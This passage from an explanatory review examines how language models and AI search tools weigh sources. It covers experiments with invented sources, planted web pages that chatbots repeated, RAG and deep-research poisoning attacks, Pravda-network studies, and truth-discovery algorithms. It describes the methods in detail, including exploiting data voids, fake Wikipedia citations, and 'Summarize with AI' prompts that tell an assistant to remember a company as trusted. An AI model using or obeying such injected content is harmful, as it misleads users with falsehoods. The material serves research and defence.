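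The copies in these tests were identical, and each was a short table about an invented subject. Real web pages usually paraphrase one another, and the experiment doesn't show how much effect paraphrases have. But verbatim copying is common enough on the web that a system that retrieves three copies of a press release and one original report could plausibly favour the press release simply because it appears more often.

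### Stated rankings and actual choices

Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which of the same invented sources they considered more credible, with questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" They tested 13 models on 15 comparisons, such as old against young or newspaper against person, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its choices between conflicting tables and was significantly stronger. In 38, or about one in five, it was significant in the opposite direction.

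Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models that favoured young people over old ones when choosing between tables. When asked directly, they named the old as more credible, as the other models did. Agreement among the models rose from 0.59 to 0.77 when they answered directly, so their stated preferences were more conventional than the ones they acted on. Khan and colleagues also found that stated and actual preferences matched well for some models and sets of sources and poorly for others. Wan and colleagues had found little correlation between the paragraphs that models called convincing and the paragraphs that changed their answers. A developer who checks a system by asking it to rate sources may therefore learn little about which pages will affect its answers.

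In *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined this gap with longer and more varied documents. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of seven sources. In roughly descending order of trustworthiness, these were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling documents with no known author. They gave each document a matching web address and placed it among irrelevant web pages in the input of the model being tested. They instructed that model to judge the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

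The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring dubious sources.** The only document that answers the question is untrustworthy, for example a short story in which a character recalls an agency's budget. The model should reply "I don't know".

- **Resolving contradictions.** A good source and a poor one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the good source's figure.

- **Active filtering.** The model writes a summary from a good source and a poor one, each containing a fact that the other lacks. It should leave out the fact from the poor source.

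The table averages the error rates for 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed documents, the three sources that appear as the poor source in every task. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Ignoring dubious sources | Resolving contradictions | Active filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99.5% | 17.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | No (reasoning off) | 93.4% | 16.3% | 60.9% |
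| Gemma 3 27B | No | 100% | 19.9% | 61.6% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 98.7% | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 97.4% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| o3 | Yes | 99.7% | 6.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 51.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks, but the figures clearly support this only for contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at ignoring dubious sources, but the other reasoning models failed almost every time. In active filtering, o3 did worse than GPT-4o. Size made little difference within a family of models.

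All the models could correctly identify which sources were better. Their errors when resolving contradictions also followed a sensible order, with Reddit the most likely to mislead them and 4chan usually the least. Their failures were in applying this knowledge. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source" and recommended caution. Its draft then alluded to a grant programme that appeared only in the story, and its final summary named it.

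The prompt may partly explain why models almost always failed to ignore dubious sources. Its instruction to discard sources "that are less trustworthy" is a little unclear when only one document covers the subject. It also required models to write only the answer, so they could not add that the figure came from a short story. A system free to qualify its answers might do better. Still, a reader given only the figure could not tell where it came from.

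Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site known to be unreliable. They inserted an invented detail in each article, such as the colour of someone's shirt, so that no model could already know the answer. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 28.8%, from an average of 20.3% across all the invented documents, including Reddit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. The real articles in each pair were closer in style than the invented documents had been, which suggests that models had relied partly on style to recognise poor sources in the earlier task.

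But Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22% of these cases, so it gave the unreliable site's answer only about 2% of the time. When asked to explain one of its "I don't know" replies, it said that Reuters was the more trustworthy source and that it didn't know because the documents conflicted. The test counts this reply as an error, but for someone relying on the answer, it is a much smaller error than repeating the falsehood.

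Document order also affected some models. GPT-4o often did better when the trustworthy document came last, and Llama 3.3 70B often did better when it came first. When Wikipedia conflicted with Reddit, order made a difference of around 20 points for both models, in opposite directions. o3-mini was mostly unaffected.

### Tests of newer models

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published SMeL Test results for 2026 models. Two other studies include newer models, but neither addresses quite the same question.

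In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested GPT-5.4, three Claude 4.5 models and two open models. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, disagreed with the rest. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the trust weight α, but used the other sources' average as the starting point instead of the model's first answer. An influence of 0 means the model's estimate equals that average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's estimate.

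A bare claim from the analyst had almost no influence. Adding a plausible description of the method gave it considerable influence, and adding statistics increased that further, even when the statistics were impossible. One message reported a margin of error of 0.03 points from 2,400 observations, which is 50 to 60 times too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst an influence of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.58. Every model caught this error in at least 95% of cases when it reviewed the message by itself. Other impossible statistics were harder to catch, and GPT-5.4 caught only about a fifth of them.

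As in the SMeL Test, the models had an ability they didn't reliably use, in this case the ability to judge a message's content. A source that can't borrow a respected name may gain influence by sounding methodical. Warnings helped somewhat more than Pradhan and Goley suggest. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 to check that the numbers were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. They conclude that no prompt made the models selective, because trust in valid statistics fell too.

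*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, as *agents* that searched the web themselves and then picked a product, a hotel or an academic paper for a user. When items met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the list of results, every model still preferred some websites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 preferred items from Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided those from Expedia.

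The team then compared pairs of items that differed by one requirement, counting only comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one item. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the websites swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Agents also favoured the same item more when the team relabelled it with a preferred website, so the name itself was part of the cause. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

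The result shows that a source's name can still outweigh relevant evidence in recent models. But choosing a hotel listing is different from judging a disputed fact, and a user may have good reasons to prefer one booking site that a list of requirements doesn't capture. The result is also weak evidence of how often those models would believe a false statement from a preferred site.

### How models rate real news outlets

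Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check employ people to rate the reliability of news outlets. Their ratings are expensive and slow to produce, as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) points out, so it is tempting to have a language model do the rating. Researchers can also compare a model's preferences among real outlets with these ratings, which they can't do for invented sources because nobody has rated them.

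Liao and Cao (2026) made the comparison with models that read images in *Brand-as-Memory*. They produced screenshots of six neutral news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The score is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", and the last column converts it to a probability.

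| Outlet | Score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | +6.32 | 99.8% |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 99.7% |
| *The Guardian* | +4.42 | 98.8% |
| BBC | +3.91 | 98.0% |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 | 81% |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 | 74% |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | 34% |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | 1.0% |

The model's ranking is close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model also made clear errors. It gave the *Daily Mail* a good score, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low, and put it above the *Daily Mirror*, which the raters place higher.

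Among the seven models, larger ones tended to have a wider gap between the best-rated and worst-rated outlets, and their rankings were closer to the human ranking. But LLaVA-OV-7B, which is about as large as the Qwen model, spread the outlets over only about a fifth of the range. Liao and Cao attribute this to differences in training data.

Liao and Cao also wrote a well-sourced version of each article and a version full of warning signs, and found that the outlet's name affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the writing did. The question was whether the page came from a credible news source, so it was sensible to consider the name. Asking whether the story was true would have been a fairer test of whether the name overrides the evidence.

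Earlier work found weaker agreement with human raters. According to Liao and Cao, an audit by Yang and Menczer (2025) gave models only the names of news sources and found only moderate agreement with experts. The models were also less willing to rate little-known outlets. Systems most need help with these outlets, because an attacker is likely to start with a new or obscure website.

### Why a consistent ranking is not calibration

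Agreement among 13 models on the order of four kinds of source might look like evidence that they have learned whom to trust. Calibration requires more than the right order. If two independent sources contradict each other on a question with two possible answers, and neither answer is more likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the first source as

odds = [q₁ / (1 − q₁)] ÷ [q₂ / (1 − q₂)]

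where q₁ and q₂ are the reliabilities of the two sources. The table works this out for a civil registry that contradicts a social media user.

| Reliability of the registry | Reliability of the user | Probability that the registry is right | Source preference of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 86% | +36 points |
| 90% | 80% | 69% | +19 points |
| 65% | 60% | 55% | +5 points |

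The registry ranks above the user in every row, but the right source preference ranges from 5 points to 36. A model with a preference of 19 points would undertrust the registry in the first case, be calibrated in the second, and overtrust it in the third. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights is invented, so it has no track record to determine which case applies. Invented names keep a model's opinion of particular outlets out of the measurement, but they also leave no true reliability to compare the measured preference with.

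Schuster and colleagues describe the ranking but do not recommend it. They argue that no ranking is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture an institution and a person from a marginalised group may know more than the official account includes. A model that always put government agencies first would be unreliable on subjects that a government had reason to lie about.

The SMeL Test comes closer to a standard of correctness, but it fixes in advance how reliable each source is. In the contradiction task, *Britannica*'s figure is always right and Reddit's is always wrong, so a model that trusted *Britannica* absolutely would get a perfect score. Real encyclopaedias contain errors, and a calibrated model would sometimes favour a specialist forum's claim over an encyclopaedia's.

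Real outlets have a track record, but the available ratings don't express it as a probability. Media Bias/Fact Check grades an outlet's factual reporting as a whole, and neither a grade nor a rank correlation measures how often the outlet's claims on a given subject are true. Liao and Cao found that the size of the models' scores also depends on how the question is worded. The 81% for the *Daily Mail* is the probability of a one-word answer to one question, so it can't be read as the share of the newspaper's claims that are true.

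## How planted web pages exploit trust in search results

When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine selects the pages it reads, whereas researchers selected them in most experiments on conflicting documents. Anyone who wants the chatbot to repeat a falsehood therefore has to get a page into the search results. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how hard this is by publishing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

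### From publication to answer

A false claim on a planted web page must go through five steps to reach a user, and the source can be checked at each one.

Nobody checks what people publish on their own websites. Germain's trick took him only 20 minutes, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on the BBC's investigation. Moderators and volunteer editors can remove a false entry from a forum or an encyclopaedia, but only after they notice it.

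**Indexing.** A search engine can return only pages it has found and stored. Google may demote or leave out sites that break its spam policies, which cover tricks such as hidden text, bought links and mass-produced pages. An attacker can publish a well-written article containing a false claim without using any of these tricks.

New websites are harder for search engines to find, which keeps some planted pages out of search results. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one test page on each of 56 thinly covered subjects. They put some pages on established domains, some on new domains that they submitted for indexing by hand, and the rest on new domains that search engines had to find on their own. The pages appeared in 31% of the chatbots' answers, or 42.3% excluding the third group. If that group made up a third of the tests, its pages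 appeared only about 8% of the time. But an attacker can submit a page for indexing by hand or buy an older domain.

AI search can also leave out reliable sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites that block Google's AI crawler appear significantly less often in AI search citations than in ordinary search results. If careful publishers block the crawler and careless ones don't, planted pages compete with fewer reliable sources.

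**Ranking.** The search engine then ranks the pages, partly by how well they match the question and partly by reputation. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, which helps anyone who can place a page on a respected site.

Germain's site had little traffic but almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists was flat, which made the topic easy to dominate. Such a topic is a *data void*, meaning that the web has so little content about it that a few pages can fill the search results. A ranking only compares the available pages, so a false page can come first if there is nothing better.

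The order in which pages are published matters more once other pages exist. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article in which she won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was probably because several blogs and the BBC had already repeated his claim, although the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, the BBC's debunking made the chatbot more likely to repeat the claim. Each of them tried only once, so the difference could also be luck.

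Software passes the search results to the model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a setup in which each result contains an address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and, when available, the text of the page. The address identifies the website but not who wrote a particular sentence on it.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, demonstrated this weakness in a simulation. They edited the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, adding one sentence that recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. An AI system that writes research reports then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

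Even after a search returns a planted page, the model can ignore it, warn the user or decline to answer. But the SMeL Test showed that models often recognise a poor source and use it anyway. In the tests by Guerra and colleagues, only 26.8% of the planted content that chatbots cited or used came with a warning. Users are the last check, and a chatbot gives them less information for judging a claim. A list of search results would show that the only evidence for Germain's title was Germain's website. A chatbot gives a finished answer, sometimes with a link, which Germain says people rarely click.

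### Two pages that support each other

Ron Stoner combined a planted page with a source that chatbots already trusted. He chose the card game 6 Nimmt!, which as far as he knew had no world championship, and claimed to be its world champion. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release there that a language model had written about his invented victory in Munich. He then added a paragraph about the championship to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the press release. The work took about twenty minutes. When he asked several chatbots who the world champion was, they named him.

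Both pages came from Stoner, although they appeared to confirm each other. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 10%, and a system assumes that Wikipedia is right 90% of the time and the unfamiliar website 60%. If the system treats the two pages as independent, it raises the probability to 60%. The Wikipedia paragraph only repeated the website, so the correct figure is 14%.

Wikipedia's editors should have caught Stoner's edit, but it lasted from early 2025 until he wrote about it in 2026. It was plausible and had a citation, and few people were likely to be checking claims about 6 Nimmt! champions. Someone removed it within minutes after he published the story. Stoner suggests looking for recent additions whose only citation is to a domain registered at about the same time, which would catch his edit without anyone having to know about the game.

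His account is anecdotal. It doesn't name the chatbots, and he didn't test the press release without the Wikipedia edit, so the website might have been enough on its own, as Germain's was.

### How often planted pages succeed

Researchers had measured attacks of this kind two years before Germain's test. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced what it calls the first "knowledge corruption" attack on retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the database that lead the model to give that answer. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with five added texts per question in a database of millions. The defences tested were not enough to stop it.

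A database of millions of texts offers little protection because the search component gives the model only the few passages most similar to the question. A text written for one question can outrank millions written for other purposes. If the model receives five passages, five planted texts can push out every genuine one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Crowding out can't fully explain those results, since genuine passages could still reach the model.

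In both studies, the attacker can write directly into the database. On the web, a planted page must first appear in the search results, so its chance of success is a product:

P(answer repeats the claim) = P(search returns the page) × P(answer repeats the claim | search returns the page)

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* assumes that at least one planted page appears for every relevant search, so the first factor is 1. This isolates how the agent handles the page, but it means the result isn't the success rate of an attack on the real web.

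Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov estimated both factors for *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the pages that three such agents retrieved were pages the public can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on one topic. An attacker can therefore add text to a page that agents are likely to find, without having to guess the user's question.

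With as few as 13 words added to one page, the agents retrieved the attacker's text in 57% to 76% of runs. According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited that text. In the introduction, the same range is the share of reports that mentioned the promoted product or place, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered snippet. If the introduction is correct, the overall mention rate would be between about 22% (0.57 × 0.38) and 39% (0.76 × 0.51).

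The team changed search results inside a simulation and posted nothing on the web, so the experiment did not test whether moderators would delete a real comment or whether a search engine would put it in the snippet. The text could influence reports without being in the snippet. When the team added it to a full Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4% of the content, agents that received the thread still mentioned the target in 30% to 53% of reports.

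The study by Guerra and colleagues covers the whole route, because their pages were on the live web. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro with neutral, excited and sceptical questions. Their 31% counts any answer in which the page appeared:

| What the answer did with the planted page | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Used its content and linked to it | 28.6% |
| Used its content without a link | 1.0% |
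| Linked to it without using its content | 1.4% |

An answer that described the page only to warn against it would still count as a success here. If 26.8% of the answers that used the planted content carried a warning, about 22% of all tests produced an answer that used it without a warning. Sceptical questions helped only slightly. The study was large enough to rule out that a user's tone or choice of chatbot halves the odds of success, but a smaller effect is possible.

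These rates apply only to people who already use the attacker's terms. The paper's example is an invented supplement called Ulvexa. A parent who has read about Ulvexa on a forum might ask a chatbot whether it is safe and find only the seller's page, but a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would probably never see it.

Attackers don't have to wait for a data void to appear. Guerra and colleagues adapted five strategies that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd had described for ordinary search engines:

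- publishing about breaking news before reliable reports exist

- inventing a new term, such as "Ulvexa"

- writing new material for an old term that other authors have abandoned

- using different words for a subject, so that people who search with those words find different pages

- answering loaded questions that reputable sources don't address.

The team also found that accurate technical terms, an early summary, citations, statistics and safety advice made chatbots more likely to retrieve and cite a page. A dishonest author can easily add all of these, even though readers might reasonably take them as signs of care.

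### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods to get them into training data or the search indexes that chatbots use. Getting them into training data is data poisoning, so only the search index route involves planted search results.

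Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. In April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others cast doubt on the claim, but about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

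The citations all came from prompts about obscure claims:

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Matched to obscure Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The team argues that citations would have appeared for all three types if the network had broadly influenced the chatbots. It concludes that the chatbots used Pravda sites when reputable sources had written little about a claim.

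Several differences could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers as false even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The five borrowed prompts can't explain the gap by themselves. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, their rate would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from NewsGuard's other prompts, its choice of chatbots, its scoring, or changes to the chatbots between the two tests. NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

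NewsGuard's figure is evidence that chatbots can repeat the network's claims under unfavourable questioning, but it is little guide to how often ordinary users see those claims. The later study is better evidence that such answers are uncommon, but it used only 13 prompts. Repeating each one 32 times shows how consistent the chatbots are rather than how they handle other claims.

The data-void explanation also fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. At most four of the 21 false answers relied on a Pravda link, so most must have had another origin. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that the chatbots made things up, though they think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts. They also inferred the voids from the prompts and didn't measure what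 the search engines returned.

Data voids and manipulation can overlap. The team doubts that the network targets voids, because the network translates stories whether or not Western media have covered them. But a publisher that translates everything will fill some voids without trying to. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues shows that an attacker can also fill one deliberately with a single page.

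A more recent study by the British think tank Demos looked at a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice (reported by Nilsson-Julien in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Euronews, July 2026). The late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organisation in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation and is under US and EU sanctions. Demos took 50 propaganda narratives from ten of its articles and asked models from five companies about them in English, French and German.

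They judged that 16.6% of the answers could serve propaganda, because the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The 16.6% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5%. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if the chatbot confirmed the claim, while Demos also counted answers that treated the claim as debatable. Demos drew all its prompts from the foundation's own articles, whose claims were so lurid that few reputable sources are likely to have discussed them. Some of the models were also old or differed from the products most people use. OpenAI said its model had been available only to developers and was now retired, and Mistral distinguished the raw model Demos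 tested from its finished assistant.

The study suggests that a false identity can work as well as choosing a topic that few other pages cover, though it doesn't show that chatbots have become worse since 2025. According to Demos, technical details on the foundation's pages made them more visible and led AI systems to treat it as a genuine human rights group. A propaganda outlet also has good reason to call itself a foundation, because models tend to favour institutions, even invented ones, over individuals.

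### Asking an assistant to trust a source

A company can also try to gain an AI assistant's trust without planting a false claim. Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes between conversations, so an assistant that saves this instruction may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks a different question.

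Microsoft examined links in emails for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Any website owner can add such a button using free code.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported earlier no longer occurred. It doesn't say how many assistants saved such a note, or measure how much a note changed later answers.

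The technique is a form of prompt injection, but a rule against obeying web pages is less useful here because the link puts the command in the box where users type their requests. Microsoft says Copilot filters out known patterns of injection and lets users view and delete saved notes, but deletion helps only users who think to check their notes. A saved note that makes an assistant trust a whole website may also benefit strangers, because the assistant may give extra weight to comments that anyone can post there.

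### What companies have changed

Google revised its spam policy on May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The old definition of spam, which Search Engine Land quotes, covered attempts to make content rank highly. The new one adds attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced. If so, those rules were in force when Germain's page got through. Dnes.bg reported after the change that people were still using the same techniques.

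The policy is easier to apply to a spammer's own website than to a comment on someone else's. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers*, cites the Cornell Tech study of deep-research agents as evidence that enforcement at the source is difficult. Google can demote a fake review site, but demoting Reddit because of one planted comment would also remove a lot of useful material. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested defences, removing all pages with public contributions stopped their attack but made the reports worse. Simple programs for spotting unusual text did not reliably find the planted sentences.

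After news coverage of an early version of the study, several online communities reported that they had been targeted with content meant to manipulate AI answers, and changed how they moderate posts. One was a Reddit forum on medical supplements. The researchers then simulated an attack using 460 questions about risky supplements and found that altering a single page could make agents recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

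Chatbot companies have disclosed less. India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*, a report on the BBC's follow-up, says chatbots now sometimes add warnings or skip questionable websites. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on their defences. The 26.8% warning rate in the study by Guerra and colleagues, published in October 2026, suggests that chatbots still usually give no warning.

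Alyukov and colleagues propose a remedy specifically for data voids, in which search engines would pass a warning to the chatbot along with the results. Search engines already show this warning above some results when they find little reliable content, though they do so inconsistently. The warning would indicate to the model that the top page ranked first only because there was almost nothing else to find.

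## Estimating reliability from agreement among sources

A system could discount a planted page more easily if it had an estimate of how reliable the page's source is. People can estimate this by checking a source's claims one at a time, but this is slow, and many claims have no trusted reference to check against. *Truth discovery* uses agreement among sources instead. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes it as combining conflicting information from several sources while estimating the reliability of each.

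At the start, neither the true answers nor the reliability of the sources is known, and estimating each depends on the other. Counting a source's mistakes requires the true answers, and judging which answers are probably true depends on how reliable the sources are.

### The basic loop

Most methods start with a guess and improve it in rounds:

1. Give every source the same weight.

2. For each question, accept the answer with the most weight behind it.

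3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones.

4. Use the scores as the new weights, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose websites A, B, C and D answer the same ten questions. A is wrong only on question 1, B only on question 2, and C only on question 3. D is wrong on all three, with answers that no one else gives. On question 1, the true answer wins with two votes, from B and C, against one for each false answer. The same happens on questions 2 and 3.

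A, B and C therefore score 0.9 and D scores 0.7, which are their actual reliabilities. In the second round, the true answer to question 1 has a weight of 1.8, against 0.9 for A's answer and 0.7 for D's. The accepted answers stay the same, so the method stops. It has identified D as the least reliable source without any outside check, because the websites give the same answer only when they are right.

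### From patient records to websites

The idea predates the web. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate errors in patient records when the patient's true response is not available. Their model gives each observer a table of error probabilities. In the notation of Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* program, e^w[k, c] is the probability that observer w reports k when the truth is c. A single score for each observer would not show, for example, that a doctor might often record moderate pain as mild but never miss severe pain.

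The method alternates between two steps. The first estimates how probable each answer is:

P(truth is c) ∝ p(c) × Π_w e^w[k_w, c]

Here p(c) is how common answer c is overall, and k_w is what observer w reported. The second step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error tables. Contradicting an answer that is 70% probable counts as 0.7 of an error. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

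Multiplying the observers' probabilities assumes that they make their mistakes independently. The model also needs a starting guess that favours the truth, because on yes-or-no questions it would fit the same reports equally well if "yes" and "no" were swapped in every estimated answer and the other estimates changed to match. The reports alone therefore cannot establish whether most observers are good or bad, and starting from a majority vote assumes that most are good.

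TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2007, applied truth discovery to websites that contradict one another. It gives each website a single score and treats a claim as true if at least one of the websites asserting it is right. If three websites with scores of 0.7 assert a claim, its probability before any adjustment is

1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 97.3%

This ignores websites that give a different answer, so the result would be the same if ten others contradicted the three. TruthFinder reduces its confidence with a fixed "dampening factor", partly to allow for websites that copy each other.

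Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, took the disagreeing sources into account. If a source is right with probability A and there are n possible false answers, its support multiplies the odds of an answer by

nA / (1 − A)

With four options, n is 3, which gives the factor that Guo and colleagues derived for a suggested answer. The model assumes that each question has one true answer, that all false answers are equally likely, and that sources are independent. The last assumption is the most problematic, and much of the paper is about replacing it.

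### Scoring millions of websites

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, applied a version of this model to 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each fact has a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, so simply counting false facts would have penalised websites for the programs' errors. In the paper's example, five extraction programs read eight pages. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. But the programs misread several pages, and together they report each nationality 12 times.

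The team's method therefore estimates two things separately. It first uses the programs' error rates to decide what each page probably states, and then works out which statements are true. In the example, it recovers the four American pages and the two Kenyan ones. If every page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible false answers, each page multiplies the odds by 10 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 15. The American answer then has a weight of 15⁴ against 15² for the Kenyan one, which gives it a probability of 99.5%. A page's score is the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight on facts that the page may not actually state:

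accuracy = Σ P(page states the fact) × P(fact is true) / Σ P(page states the fact)

The method then updates the error rates of the extraction programs and repeats the whole process.

Many pages contain too few facts to score. About 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five, so the team combined small pages from the same website. The team could also treat a website's birth dates and its birthplaces as two separate sources. This allows reliability to vary by subject but leaves less evidence for each score. There were enough facts to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

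The scores measured something different from popularity. The team checked ten facts from each of 100 websites that scored above 0.9, and 85 websites passed all its tests. The other 15 failed because the facts were trivial, off topic or badly extracted, not because they were false. Only 20 of the 85 ranked highly on PageRank, which scores pages by the links they receive. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

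This is good evidence that a very high score usually identifies an accurate website, but it doesn't show that a website with a score of 0.7 is right 70% of the time. A website could also earn a high score from trivial facts and then publish a falsehood about something else. For example, the facts extracted from a Hindi film site were mostly that the films were in Hindi.

When the team used outside information from Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the starting scores, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and the actual share of true facts fell from 0.042 to 0.004. However, more than half of the test labels also came from Freebase, so some of this improvement may be closer agreement with Freebase rather than with the truth.

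### RA-RAG

A retrieval system can use the same loop to decide which sources to consult. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a system called RA-RAG, short for Reliability-Aware RAG, and later revised the paper in 2025. Standard RAG searches all documents together and takes those most relevant to the question, so an unreliable website with closely matching pages can supply most of them. RA-RAG keeps the sources apart:

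1. It retrieves three documents from a single source, and a language model answers from those alone or replies "I don't know".

2. A filter compares the answer with the documents. If they don't support it, the filter replaces it with "I don't know".

3. After repeating this for other sources, the system groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018". A separate model checks whether each answer implies the other.

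4. The group with the most weight behind it wins.

The vote in the last step is

answer = the u that maximises Σᵢ vᵢ · 1(yᵢ = u)

where yᵢ is the answer from source i, vᵢ is that source's weight, and the 1(...) term equals 1 if the source gave answer u and 0 if it didn't.

To set the weights, the system runs a separate set of fact-checking questions before anyone uses it. Every source starts with a weight of 1. After each round of voting, the system calculates

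wᵢ = (answers from source i that match the winner) / (answers from source i other than "I don't know")

vᵢ = N wᵢ − 1

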